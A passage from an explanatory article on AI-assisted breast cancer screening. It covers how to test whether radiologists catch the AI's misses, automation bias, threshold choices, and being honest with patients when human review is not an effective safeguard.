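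| AI misses found without AI | AI misses found with AI | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | The AI does little or no harm to the search | Carry on, and test again after a year or a software update |
| 70% | 45% | Reviewers defer to the AI or search less | Hide its output at first, allow more time per case or retrain, then test again |
| 20% | 18% | Reviewers can't recognise these targets | Train them on such cases or change the AI's threshold, and don't count on review as a safeguard |

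Retraining should use cases the AI actually missed and give reviewers feedback, not just a general warning about automation bias. If reviewers miss more when they read faster, the hospital should give them more time, even if it bought the AI to save time.

According to AuntMinnie, Taib's team advises AI companies to choose thresholds that minimise misses without increasing the number of marks. This is difficult because lowering a threshold usually adds marks. Exams with more marks also took longer to read, with a median of 34 seconds for those with four or more and 25 seconds for those with none. A new threshold also changes which cancers the AI misses, so the hospital would have to measure its reviewers' hit rate again.

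If reviewers still find only one in five of the AI's misses after all this, the hospital should stop describing their review as a safeguard. It might keep radiologists for other work, such as dismissing false alarms or explaining results to patients. But it should tell patients and regulators that an all-clear depends almost entirely on the AI, and it shouldn't treat a radiologist's signature as evidence that a second check would have caught a cancer the AI missed.
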